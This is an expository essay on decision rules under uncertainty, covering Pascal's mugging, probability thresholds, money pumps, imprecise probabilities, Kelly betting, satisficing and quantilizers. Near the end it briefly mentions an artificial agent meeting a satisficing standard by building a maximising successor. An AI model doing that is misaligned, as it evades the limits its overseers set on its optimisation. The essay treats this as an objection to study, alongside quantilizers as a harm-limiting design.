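Grouping matters for harms too. In another of Kosonen's examples, someone celebrates by firing a gun into the air above a dense crowd. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. An agent that applies its threshold to each person separately will treat the shot as harmless and count only the crowd's enjoyment of the noise.

The missiles as Chappell describes them are no objection to the epistemic justification, because each missile's chance of working is small but known, so nobody should ignore it. The justification is harder to defend if engineers can say only that the chance lies between zero and 1 in 900 million. Rethink Priorities regards this as the case that casts the most doubt on the rule, and suggests acting on a higher figure, because wasting a missile is much less serious than losing the planet.

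That advice is sensible for the asteroid, but it comes close to justifying giving the mugger the wallet, because losing a wallet is also much less serious than missing a thousand quadrillion happy days. The two cases differ only if the mugger's story, unlike the asteroid, has rivals that favor keeping the wallet, such as the second mugger with a better offer. Listing the rivals takes imagination, and an agent that thinks of only one remote possibility will wrongly conclude that this possibility has no rivals.

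### Choices made one at a time

Grouping one person's choices over time causes a similar problem. Pruss considers this the biggest objection to small-probability discounting, particularly for anyone who thinks eternal life is a real possibility. Someone with an endless future who regularly turns down a small chance of a gigantic benefit will almost surely miss an infinite amount of value. Pruss would therefore apply his caps to policies instead of single decisions, so that a small chance is not trimmed if it comes up often enough.

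Choosing whole policies also has strange effects. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and lottery tickets cost almost nothing. An agent that will be offered one ticket with a 0.75-in-a-million chance of winning should plan to refuse it. If it will be offered two such tickets with independent draws, it should plan to buy both, because the chance of winning at least once is about 1.5 in a million.

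Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will offer the agent a ticket with a 1.5-in-a-million chance of winning. Before the agent knows whether the offer will come, its chance of getting the offer and winning is 0.75 in a million, which is below its threshold, so it plans to refuse. If the offer arrives, the chance of winning is above the threshold and the agent wants to buy. If the agent used assistants who each decided on a single offer, it would have to give them a lower threshold than its own in the two-ticket case and a higher one here to carry out its plans.

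An agent that ignores these connections can end up taking a gamble it meant to avoid. Kosonen imagines an agent with a threshold just under 1%. Its first gamble offers a 1% chance of $10, and otherwise it loses a cent. If it wins, it can stake the winnings on a 1% chance of $10,000, and otherwise it ends up $10 down. If it wins again, it can take a 1% chance of $10 million, and otherwise it ends up $10,000 down. Each gamble looks good when it is offered, so the agent accepts them all. It would have refused the combined gamble as a single offer, since that gives a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million and a near-certain loss.

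None of these odds are vague, so an agent that discounts only vague probabilities avoids the puzzles. But vague risks also accumulate. If the agent adopts a thousand untested technologies and ignores a vague chance of disaster from each, it can't tell whether the combined risk has become too large to ignore.

### Paying to keep what one already has

Kosonen's most serious objection is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that is certain to leave it worse off. The version below uses a prize of $100 instead of Kosonen's $1. The agent measures gains and losses from zero, follows stochastic discounting and has a threshold of 2%.

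The agent would decline a bet with a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 50% chance of losing $1 million. It holds a contract that pays $100 in 98% of cases and gives it this bet in the other 2%. Overall, the contract has a 99% chance of paying $100 and a 1% chance of costing $1 million. The agent ignores the 1% chance, so it values the contract at $99.

1. A trader offers to replace the contract with an identical one, for a fee of 50 cents. He adds that if the agent declines and the 2% case comes up, he will let it swap the bad bet for nothing, free of charge.
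2. The agent looks ahead. In the 2% case it would face an even chance of losing $1 million, which is far above its threshold, so it would accept the free swap. Declining the fee therefore amounts to a 98% chance of $100 and a 2% chance of nothing, which is worth $98.
3. Paying the fee leaves a 99% chance of $99.50, and the agent still ignores the chance of the loss. This is worth about $98.50, so the agent pays.

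It now holds its original contract but has lost 50 cents. Declining both offers would have left it 50 cents better off in every case. It also paid to give up a free chance to get out of the bad bet.

The agent could avoid the fee by deciding in advance to decline both offers and sticking to that plan. In the 2% case, it would then have to keep an even chance of losing $1 million when it could get rid of that risk for free. Kosonen thinks no reasonable view implies that it should do this, and the example gets worse as the loss grows, since the agent ignores the loss whatever its size. She tries several other policies for looking ahead and finds none that solves the problem. She also notes that agents with unbounded utility functions are open to a different kind of money pump even if they ignore no probabilities, so the objection is not by itself a reason to stop ignoring small ones.

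An agent that discounts on epistemic grounds would reject the trader's offer, because it knows that the chance of losing $1 million is 1% and has no reason to ignore it. Kosonen's pump could still exploit such an agent when probabilities are near the limit of what its evidence can distinguish. The agent might consider an event just likely enough to take into account, ignore a disaster half as likely, and then have to take the disaster into account once the event had happened.

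### When the ignored outcome is the disaster

A rule that ignores improbable rewards usually also ignores improbable catastrophes. A factory owner who ignored probabilities below one in a million would accept a 0.9-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth to save a dollar. If 10,000 owners reasoned this way about independent risks, the chance of extinction would be close to 1%.

For an agent with correct probabilities and a bounded utility function, Pruss's rule can cause only a limited loss of expected utility. If the best outcome is worth R more than the worst and the threshold is ε, each cap changes the expected utility of an act by at most εR/2. As with errors in probability, the agent's regret is at most twice that, or εR. For the earlier agent whose worst outcome was the death of eight billion people, a threshold of one in a million could lead to up to 8,000 more expected deaths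 in a single decision. If utility has no lower limit, ignoring the worst outcomes can cause an arbitrarily large loss of expected utility.

The agent could ignore improbable gains but count improbable losses. It would then refuse Bostrom's mugger, who promises a reward, but pay Yudkowsky's, who threatens harm. To resist both, it must also ignore some improbable disasters, and it needs a criterion other than size for choosing which ones.

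An agent can sometimes use the quality of the evidence to decide which small probabilities to take seriously. Kosonen estimates that, given the results of astronomers' sky searches, the chance of a large asteroid causing human extinction in the next hundred years is about 1 in 15 billion. This is far below most proposed thresholds for ignoring a probability, but it rests on observations, whereas Yudkowsky's mugger offers only his word. There are also no such observations for the risk that a new technology could kill everyone in a way nobody has foreseen. An agent that counts small probabilities only when it has specific evidence for them will therefore ignore this risk along with the mugger's threat.

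## Deciding without a single trusted probability distribution

An agent who can say only that a probability lies between zero and 1 in 900 million can evaluate each act across that whole range instead of picking one figure from it. Decision theorists call the set of probability distributions she uses a credal set.

The best-known case for credal sets comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red than if it is black. They would also rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. No single probability distribution supports both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than black, while the second requires black to be more likely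 than red, since yellow wins in both of its bets.

People who choose this way prefer known odds to unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. This preference can look sensible, though it may be a mistake. Suppose a gambler knows that the players in one tennis match are evenly matched, and knows nothing about the players in another. She has no reason to favour either player in either match, so if she had to give a single probability that a particular player will win, it would be 50% in both. She might still reasonably bet only on the match she understands. A credal set distinguishes the two cases because the player's probability of winning stays close to 50% in the familiar match but ranges from about 0% to about 100% in the other.

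### Three rules for one coin

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several decision rules using a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. The table lists four of his six acts, with their expected utilities at each end of that range. The other two acts do not affect the results below.

| Act | Utility if heads | Utility if tails | Expected utility at 0.28 | Expected utility at 0.70 |
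|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| Mixed bet | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| Sure payment | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

An agent who insists on a single distribution has to pick one arbitrarily. If she picks the midpoint, 0.49, as the probability of heads, she takes the mixed bet. She bets on tails if she picks a probability below 0.40, and on heads if she picks one above two thirds. If she picks 0.39 and the correct probability is 0.70, she bets on tails and loses 1.6 units of expected utility.

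Under Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), she should choose the act whose lowest expected value across the range of probabilities is highest. That act is the sure payment, at 2.35, slightly above the mixed bet's 2.28. Her regret is then at most 0.53, whichever probability in the range is correct.

Maximality is more permissive, rejecting an act only if a single alternative has a higher expectation under every distribution in the set. Here it rejects none of the acts. For example, the mixed bet has a higher expectation than the sure payment only if the probability of heads is above 0.35.

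E-admissibility keeps an act only if it is best under at least one distribution. The heads, tails and mixed bets all pass. The sure payment, which Γ-maximin selects, fails because at any probability of heads at least one of the three bets is worth 2.4 or more.

Troffaes gives a reason to prefer E-admissibility. If the agent bets on tails with probability 20% and takes the mixed bet with probability 80%, she can expect 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which beats the sure 2.35. But this counts against Γ-maximin only if she cannot randomise, because if she can, Γ-maximin also selects the 20/80 mixture.

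Suppose Pascal's probabilities that Bostrom's mugger will keep his promise range from zero to one in a billion. Under Γ-maximin, Pascal keeps his wallet however much the mugger promises, because in the worst case the promise is worth nothing. If the range started even slightly above zero, a large enough promise would make him hand it over. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens harm instead. Refusing him is worst if the threat has a probability of one in a billion, so a large enough threat makes Pascal pay even when his range starts at zero. Maximality and E-admissibility permit Pascal to pay or refuse either mugger, provided the promise or threat is large enough.

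### Trusting a distribution with weight 1 − ε

An agent often has a distribution she mostly trusts. In the contamination model, she gives it a weight of 1 − ε and allows the remaining ε to follow any distribution. Every distribution in her credal set then gives each event a probability within ε of the one her trusted distribution gives it, so the 2δR limit on regret applies with δ = ε.

Under Γ-maximin, the worst that the untrusted part can do is to put all its weight on the act's worst outcome. The cautious value of an act is therefore

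(1 − ε) × EU(A) + ε × (worst utility of A)

Suppose an act has an expected utility of 10 and a worst outcome of −1,000, and ε is 0.01. Its cautious value is 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so a sure 0 is better. If the worst outcome were −500, the value would be 9.9 − 5 = 4.9, and the agent should take the act. The act and the sure 0 tie when the worst outcome is −990.

The formula resembles the one Ord and colleagues used for flawed safety arguments, except that it uses the worst case for what happens if the argument fails. In return, if the agent's credal set contains the correct distribution and she has an option with a certain utility of 0, she never chooses an act whose true expected utility is below 0.

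The guarantee disappears when utility has no lower limit. For any outcome the agent considers, there is then a worse one, and the untrusted part can put all its weight on that. The cautious value becomes

(1 − ε) × 10 + ε × (−∞) = −∞

for every ε above zero. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ makes no difference. If every act could conceivably lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes, every act has a value of minus infinity, and the agent cannot even decide whether to take an umbrella.

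Maximality can still favor taking the umbrella, because it compares the two acts in each state before taking the worst case. Taking the umbrella makes the walker 5 units better off if it rains and 5 worse off if it doesn't. With a 60% chance of rain, the expected difference is 1. Contamination with ε = 0.01 reduces it to 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94 at worst, so taking the umbrella is still better under every distribution in the set. This holds however large her other stakes are, as long as the umbrella doesn't affect them. If the difference in utility between two acts is unbounded in both directions, maximality permits both.

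The agent can also restrict the extreme outcomes. If nothing worse than eight billion deaths is possible and each death counts as −1, contamination with ε = 0.01 lowers an act's value by at most about 80 million. That penalty is finite but would still dominate most decisions. She can also require the probability of a loss to fall quickly as its size grows. If the untrusted part gives a loss greater than x a probability of at most 1/x², for every x above 1, its expected loss is at most 2 and the penalty is at most 0.02. If the limit is only 1/x, the expected loss can be infinite. The agent must therefore trust a claim about the probabilities of extreme losses, even though she set ε aside because she did not trust her probabilities. Troffaes avoids this difficulty by assuming that gains and losses are bounded.

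### Outcomes missing from the list

All these rules start from a list of states and outcomes, and "worst utility" means the lowest utility among the outcomes the agent has listed. Leonard Savage, whose theorem derives probabilities from preferences, called such a simplified model a small world.

In his standard example, a cook decides whether to add another egg to an omelet. If she adds it and it is fresh, she gets a large omelet, worth 10. If she adds it and it is rotten, the omelet is ruined and worth 0. If she leaves it out, she gets a small omelet, worth 6. If the egg has a 90% chance of being fresh, adding it has an expected value of 9, more than the 6 from leaving it out, so she should add it.

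In the wider world, "a large omelet" is a gamble. Suppose an egg that seems fresh has a one in a thousand chance of making her dangerously ill, an outcome worth −5,000. The large omelet is then worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 5,000 = 4.99. Adding the egg is worth only about 4.5, so she should leave it out. Using ε-contamination would not have accounted for this risk, because the worst outcome on her list was a ruined omelet. With ε = 0.01, adding the egg still had a cautious value of 8.91.

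A small world gives the right answer if its outcomes have the values a full analysis would assign them. The cook cannot check this without doing the full analysis. Savage contrasted the proverb "look before you leap" with the advice to cross bridges when one comes to them. He thought nobody could follow the first completely, and left the choice of a small world to judgement and experience.

### Knowing the axioms but not the theorems

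Sometimes an agent has all the information she needs but has not worked out what follows from it. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, imagines offering someone a choice between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is a 1 and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit is not a 1, the box contains $200 in every logically possible state, so the standard theory treats it as a sure $200. But a real person does not know the digit. If she considers all ten digits equally likely, the box is worth $180 to her on average but has a 10% chance of being empty, and she might prefer the $100.

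Lipman represents her uncertainty by adding impossible worlds, such as one where the digit is 1. He begins with what she would choose after learning various pieces of information. If two logically equivalent statements lead her to different choices, he adds states where one is true and the other false. He then proves that, under certain conditions, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility over the enlarged set of states.

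One of the conditions excludes many real agents. It requires that if an agent can infer a second fact from a first, and a third from the second, she can also infer the third from the first. Someone with only a minute to think may infer the second fact but run out of time before reaching the third.

The theorem also can't help her decide what probability to give a 1, or whether to spend an hour calculating the digit. It only describes choices she already makes, and different sets of impossible worlds can describe the same choices. Savage suspected in 1967 that a theory would run into paradox if it dropped the assumption that agents know the logical consequences of their knowledge, but he could not prove it. Lipman avoids one source of trouble because the impossible worlds are part of the theorist's description of the agent, and she never has to rank bets on the supposition that arithmetic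 is false.

### Decision trees cut short

Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, discusses possibilities that the agent has never considered. His example comes from the *Odyssey*. Sailors who have not heard of the Sirens think they can either pass the island and get home early or go round it and get home late. They take the short route, and the Sirens' singing lures them ashore to die. The sorceress Circe warns Odysseus of the danger and tells him that he can block his crew's ears with wax and have himself tied to the mast, so that he can listen and survive.

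Through ordinary learning, an agent finds out which of the states on her list is true. Circe's advice adds new states to the list, along with new outcomes and options. Hammond calls this enlivening the decision tree, a diagram in which choices and chance events branch into further choices and events.

No agent can follow every branch of a decision tree to its end. Hammond therefore has the agent cut the tree where her analysis stops and, at each cut, estimate the expected utility she would have found by analysing the missing part. The agent then works backwards through the tree, averaging over the branches at each chance event and taking the best branch at each choice. Chess programs do something similar in Monte Carlo tree search, where they estimate the value of a position by playing out many partly random continuations.

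The agent can also add a branch for "something I have not thought of". Suppose a project is worth 20 if everything goes as expected, which she considers 99% likely. If she values the other branch at −500, the project is worth 19.8 − 5 = 14.8. If she values it at −3,000, the project is worth −10.2 and she should drop it. Under the contamination model, she would assign that branch the value of the worst possible outcome, whereas Hammond asks for her best estimate. This keeps the project's value finite even if utility has no lower limit, as long as she can give an estimate.

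The agent revises the tree between decisions. Hammond illustrates the danger of skipping this revision with a game in which Vladimir Kramnik, a world chess champion, allowed checkmate in one move. Hammond suggests that Kramnik had planned his own move several turns earlier and never re-examined the position.

Hammond shows that if the tree is finite, every branch has a probability above zero, and the agent can give each cut a single value, then she can maximise expected utility in the shortened tree by the usual method. He acknowledges that this does not make her estimates correct, and that full rationality would require good reasons for them. His method also cannot help with a surprise she has not modelled at all, like the one that killed the sailors. If her utility function is unbounded, her error in valuing a cut can be arbitrarily large, and a mugger would try to influence those values.

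### How much caution is too much?

Γ-maximin can make an agent give up a lot to avoid an unlikely loss. If she knows nothing about the probabilities, the rule ranks acts only by their worst outcomes, so she would take a sure 1 over a machine that pays 1,000 if it works and nothing if it fails.

A common remedy is to average the worst and best expectations, giving the best a weight of α. In the coin example, the agent takes the mixed bet if α is between one sixth and about 0.86. Averaging makes her less timid, but it also makes agents vulnerable to Bostrom's mugger again. If Pascal's probability that the mugger will keep his promise ranges from zero to one in a billion, and α is one half, Pascal hands over his wallet for any promise worth more than two billion wallets. And if utility has no limit in either direction, contamination makes the worst expectation minus infinity and the best plus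 infinity, so their average is undefined.

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who devised the tennis example, propose that the agent discard distributions that her evidence supports too weakly and apply Γ-maximin to the rest. This is a more promising way to deal with muggers, since nobody has good evidence for a distribution on which they keep their word. The agent still has to decide how much support is enough, just as she had to choose a threshold for ignoring small probabilities.

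Expected-utility reasoning can recommend caution without a special rule. Suppose a company can build a dam now for a gain of 10, or wait a year at a cost of 1. If the decision tree includes only these outcomes, building now is better. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that researchers will discover during the year that the valley is valuable, in which case having flooded it is worth −40. Building now is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 1 = 8, because the company can still cancel the dam. Hammond cites similar reasoning by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in 1974, and suggests that it may help to justify the precautionary principle, which says that people should not carry out a possibly harmful policy while scientists disagree about it.

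The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle gives governments no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. The dam calculation avoids this problem by comparing the risks of both options. But it depends on the 10% and the −40, so it doesn't help an agent who distrusts such figures.

### Too many permitted acts

Maximality and E-admissibility have the opposite fault, since they may not settle the choice. In *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) give an example with five acts in which maximality rejects only one. They propose rules that limit the length of the shortlist of remaining acts. One rule calculates, for each possible shortlist, how much expected utility the agent might lose by taking the shortlist's best-placed act when a better one lies outside it. It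 then picks the shortlist with the lowest possible loss.

In their example, the best shortlist of one act contains the fourth act, with a worst loss of 3, and the best shortlist of two contains the first and second acts, with a worst loss of 1.4. Because the best single act is not in the best pair, an agent cannot build such a shortlist by adding one act at a time. She also still has to choose an act from the shortlist.

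The philosopher Isaac Levi applies further tests to the E-admissible acts, the last of which selects the act whose worst *outcome* is best. In the coin example, the bets on heads and tails can each pay nothing, while the mixed bet pays at least 2, so Levi's agent takes the mixed bet. This seems better than taking the sure payment, which is not the best act at any probability. If losses are unbounded, though, an act may have no worst outcome to compare.

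One can also accept the indecision. Clifton and his co-author favour suspending judgement when an agent's principles do not settle a question. They expect an impartial altruist who does this to be clueless about many choices that affect the distant future. Her cluelessness may honestly reflect what she knows, but she still has to act, and maximality gives her no reason to refuse a mugger rather than pay him.

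### Choices that depend on later choices

Problems also arise when an agent with a credal set faces one choice after another. The philosopher Adam Elga describes a pair of bets on the same event, which could be the coin landing heads:

- Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails.
- Bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails.

Suppose bet A loses $10 if a coin lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails, while bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. An agent who takes both gains $5 for certain. But if the probability of heads could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.70, the expected loss could be as high as $2.50 on bet A and $3 on bet B. Maximality permits the agent to decline each bet as it is offered. Γ-maximin requires her to decline both if she evaluates each one alone, so she misses the certain $5.

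Looking ahead solves this case, because an agent who knows B is coming can plan to take both. It does not solve the next one, which uses Ellsberg's urn. A dealer draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $100 whatever she does. Otherwise, he tells her it is not yellow and lets her bet on red or black to win the same $100.

1. Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow. The chance of that is exactly two thirds, so the plan is worth about $67. A plan to bet on red could be worth as little as $33, because there may be no yellow balls. Under Γ-maximin she plans to bet on black.
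2. Suppose she learns that the ball is not yellow. The chance that it is red is now at least one third, whereas the chance that it is black could be zero. Under Γ-maximin she now prefers to bet on red.
3. If she foresees this, she will pay up to about $33 before the draw to commit herself to black. Suppose she pays $10. She then ends up $10 worse off, whichever ball comes out, than if she had kept the money and bet on black when the time came.

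An agent with a single distribution never has this problem. If she considers red more likely than black before the draw, she still does after learning that the ball is not yellow.

Clifton and his co-author reply that an agent can have a credal set and still avoid sure losses. They point to a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which determines which whole plans are permissible. The agent picks one and follows it. For the urn, she could plan to bet on black and then do so, because black remains the better bet under some of her distributions. The essay also mentions a view on which a person's later self is a different decision-maker, with no duty to protect her earlier self from a sure loss. On that view, the agent may change her mind when it is time to bet, but her earlier self would have been wise to bind her to the plan in advance.

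### What good performance can settle

Clifton and his co-author consider four things it could mean for an agent to choose, from the many available rules, the one that "performs best", and argue that none of them gives her much guidance.

Avoiding sure losses is too weak a standard for choosing a decision procedure, because too many procedures meet it. An agent who avoids sure losses behaves as if she had some probabilities and utilities, but this doesn't determine which ones she should have or require her to write any down.

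Many learning methods provably do well in the long run, coming close to the best available strategy after enough trials. The proofs assume that the agent can keep trying strategies and see how they turn out, so they don't cover a catastrophe that ends the trials, or effects in the distant future that the agent will never observe.

Past success seems more useful, but it supports a rule only if the causes of that success are still present. Going with one's gut, for example, may work well for judging people but poorly for picking shares. To tell whether a rule will work again, the agent needs beliefs about why it worked before, and she cannot justify all of those beliefs by their past success without starting a regress.

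The last possibility is that a good rule recommends what already seems right. Some people reject credal sets because they can leave us clueless about whether trying to do good helps, which seems absurd. Clifton and his co-author answer that if acts matter for their consequences, an attractive recommendation is not by itself evidence that the rule behind it is sound.

The essay concludes that the agent also needs principles that do not depend on performance, such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses. A commenter objected that people accept such principles only because they have tended to give correct answers. The essay's notes contain a reply taken from Yudkowsky. The hypothesis that Occam's razor works until 8 October 2007 and then stops fits all the evidence up to that date just as well as the hypothesis that it always works. Anyone who prefers the second hypothesis because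 it is simpler is already using the razor.

The essay's argument is weaker for everyday choices, where an agent can compare a rule's results with those of its rivals over hundreds of similar cases. Even when the stakes are rare and enormous, the agent can rule out some procedures by their performance, such as one that has it pay $10 to be held to a bet it could have made for free. But it cannot use performance to decide whether ε should be 0.01 or 0.0001, or which disasters to leave off the list.

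## Limiting the stakes and the search for the best option

An agent that cannot tell how far to trust its probabilities can still control how much it risks on them. It can also limit its search for the option with the highest estimate, since a harder search turns up more options that only look good.

### How much to bet on a coin

Imagine a gambler who can bet at even money, as often as she likes, on a coin that lands heads with probability p. Each time she stakes a fraction f of her wealth on heads. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets the share of wins approaches p, so the logarithm of her wealth grows by an average of

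g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

per bet. Growth is fastest where the slope of g is zero, which happens when

p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f)

Multiplying out gives f = 2p − 1. This is the Kelly rule for an even-money bet, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. If heads has a 55% chance, the gambler should stake 10% of her wealth on each toss. If the chance is 50% or less, she should not bet on heads.

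An agent whose utility equals its money would instead stake everything on every bet, because each bet multiplies its expected wealth by 1 + f(2p − 1), which increases with f. With a 55% coin, it has a 99.75% chance of being ruined within ten bets. In the other 0.25% of cases, £1,000 becomes £1,024,000, which brings the average to about £2,600. The agent has the probability exactly right and has chosen the best policy by its own standard.

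Now suppose the gambler follows the Kelly rule but believes that heads has a 65% chance when the true figure is 55%. She stakes 30%, three times too much. A more cautious gambler with the same belief stakes half of what the rule recommends:

| Stake | Average log growth per bet | £1,000 after 55 wins in 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Kelly, correct belief) | +0.005 | £1,650 |
| 15% (half Kelly, mistaken belief) | +0.004 | £1,453 |
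| 30% (full Kelly, mistaken belief) | −0.016 | £198 |

The full-Kelly gambler loses most of her money even though the coin favours her. When the edge e = 2p − 1 is small, g(f) is close to ef − f²/2, which is zero at f = 2e. Anyone who stakes more than about twice the correct fraction will therefore lose money in the long run. A half-Kelly gambler avoids this as long as the edge she believes she has is no more than about four times the true one. But if the coin were fair, even she would lose money, and staking 15% would shrink her wealth by about 1.1% per bet.

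Caution slows growth when the belief is right. If heads had a 65% chance, a bettor's money would grow about three quarters as fast with half Kelly as with full Kelly. After 65 wins in 100 bets, £1,000 would become about £30,000 with half Kelly and £97,000 with full Kelly.

Investors face the same problem. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) simulates a stock that either rises by half or falls by a third, with equal chances, alongside a bond that pays 5%. The stock's average return is higher, at 8.3%, but money kept entirely in it has a long-run growth rate of zero because a rise and a fall cancel out. Long-run growth is highest with about 20% in the stock and the rest in bonds. An investor with 46% in the stock does slightly worse than one who holds only bonds.

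### Why betting less resembles shrinking the estimate

For small edges, the Kelly stake is proportional to the estimated edge, so staking half the Kelly amount, which can look like an arbitrary safety margin, amounts to believing in half the edge. *Optimal Betting* (2025) cites earlier results linking fractional Kelly to full Kelly on shrunken estimates. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) acknowledges that the choice of fraction is still arbitrary.

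*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) derives the fraction that maximises growth. If τ² is the variance of the true edges among available bets, whose average edge is zero, and σ² is the variance of the gambler's errors, she should stake a share

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

of what the Kelly rule recommends for her raw estimate. This is the weight in the shrinkage formula. Half Kelly is right when the errors vary as much as the edges do, and full Kelly then gives no expected growth at all. A gambler who has already shrunk her estimate should not also halve her stake for the same reason, or she will count her doubts twice.

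So even with fractional Kelly, she still has to know how unreliable she is. Its advantage is that staking too little does less harm than staking too much. Staking half the correct amount loses a quarter of the growth, while staking double loses all of it.

### When the bet comes only once

The argument for the Kelly rule relies on the law of large numbers, by which the share of wins approaches p over many bets. It also assumes that the gambler can choose the size of each stake and carry her winnings forward. A patient deciding whether to have a risky operation can do neither, because she cannot have only part of the operation and, if she dies, she has no later bets with which to recover the loss.

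The rule also maximises expected utility in a single bet if utility is the logarithm of wealth, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed. The justification then depends on the agent's utility function and does not require repeated bets. An agent that values each extra life or pound equally has no such reason to limit its stake in a single favourable bet.

Long odds show how much depends on being able to vary the stake. If a win pays b times the stake, the same derivation gives

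f = p − (1 − p)/b

The Kelly stake, as a fraction of wealth, is always less than the probability p of winning, however large the prize. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his word, he should hand over less than a quadrillionth of his wealth.

The mugger, however, wants the whole wallet or nothing. If the wallet holds a thousandth of Pascal's wealth, losing it lowers his logarithmic utility by about 0.001. To make up for that, the prize must multiply his wealth by roughly e to the power of a trillion, which a mugger who offers numbers like 3^^^^3 can easily exceed. If the wallet holds everything Pascal owns, he refuses however large the prize, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

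### Stopping at good enough

Some agents cannot reduce their stakes but can still avoid picking the option with the most inflated estimate. The economist Herbert Simon observed in the 1950s that real decision-makers usually set a standard and take the first option that meets it, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. Someone who wants a long straw from a large heap, for example, will pull out straws until one is long enough.

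Satisficing saves effort, but it doesn't remove selection error. An option can meet the standard because it is good or because the agent has overrated it, so the accepted options include too many overrated ones. The 2013 working paper *The Satisficer's Curse* names this problem by analogy with the optimizer's curse.

Suppose the true values of the options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors in the agent's estimates have the same distribution. If the agent takes the first option with an estimate of at least 2, it examines about 13 options on average. The accepted option has an average estimate of 2.64 but an average true value of only 1.32, well below the agent's threshold of 2.

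Shrinkage corrects this by halving every estimate, given these numbers, so an agent that wants an expected value of at least 2 should wait for an estimate of at least 4. Only about one option in 430 has an estimate that high, and the search takes more than thirty times as long as waiting for an estimate of at least 2.

Satisficing also leaves open which acceptable option the agent will take. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), a summary of work by Jessica Taylor at the institute, mentions the objection that an artificial agent could meet its standard by building another agent that maximises, which satisficing does not rule out.

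### Stopping when things get worse

The estimate may also leave something out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth considers a world with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y), whose total value is x + y. Resources are limited, so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and neither good can fall below zero. An agent that can measure only happiness starts with 3 units of each. Unused resources let it raise happiness to about 3.6 without reducing beauty, bringing the total to 6.6. After that, more happiness requires less beauty. The agent ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, a lower total than the 6 it started with.

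The damage depends on the starting point. An agent that began with 2 units of each would finish slightly better off, at 4.25 instead of 4. Neth argues that maximising an incomplete measure will eventually make things worse if the starting point includes enough of some unmeasured good. In his example, a university department counts publications, which encourages research at first but later encourages people to publish the same paper several times.

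His most practical remedy is "chill optimization", in which the agent pursues its measure until things start to get worse, then stops and looks for a better one. The agent needs some sense of whether things are improving overall, but it does not have to measure the goods that its current measure leaves out. This is reasonable for the department, whose members will notice when the papers get worse. Chill optimization does not protect against a catastrophe that arrives in a single step.

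### Choosing at random from a trusted set

Taylor's quantilizer makes satisficing more precise and gives it a guarantee. The agent starts with a default, a probability distribution over actions that it has some reason to trust, such as one based on what a person in its position might do. It ranks the actions by estimated expected utility, keeps actions from the top down until their default probabilities add up to some fraction q, and then draws one of them at random in proportion to those probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top tenth of the default distribution, and a quantilizer with q = 1 imitates the default.

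The guarantee takes three lines to prove. Let γ(a) be the default probability of action a, and let c(a) be the harm it would do, which is zero or more and which the agent's estimates may miss completely. Any action that the agent keeps has probability P(a) = γ(a)/q, and any that it discards has probability 0. Either way, P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, and so

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of the default. The proof requires no limit on the size of utilities or the errors in them, so the guarantee holds even if the agent's utility function is unbounded, provided the expected harm of the default is finite.

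A company might have to choose among 1,000 plans that are equally likely under its default. The plans' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but one plan would cause a loss of 5,000 that its score leaves out. The table shows the worst case, in which that plan has the highest score.

| Choice | Average score | Expected hidden loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan (q = 1) | 50 | 5 | 45 |
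| Top 32% | 84 | 16 | 68 |
| Top 10% | 95 | 50 | 45 |
| Top 1% | 99.5 | 500 | about −400 |
| Highest score | 100 | 5,000 | −4,900 |

A fraction of about 32% gives the best guaranteed value here. If the hidden loss were a hundred times smaller, the best fraction would be about 3%. To choose q well, the company needs to know the expected hidden loss from picking a plan at random. It can sometimes learn this from experience, because the default describes what people actually do. It has no comparable way to learn how bad the highest-scoring plan might be.

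No other rule with the same limit on expected harm can achieve a higher expected score. If a rule gave some action more than 1/q times its default probability, all the hidden harm might come from that action, and expected harm could then exceed the limit. A rule that gives no action more than 1/q times its default probability gets the highest expected score by putting as much probability as allowed on the highest-scoring actions.

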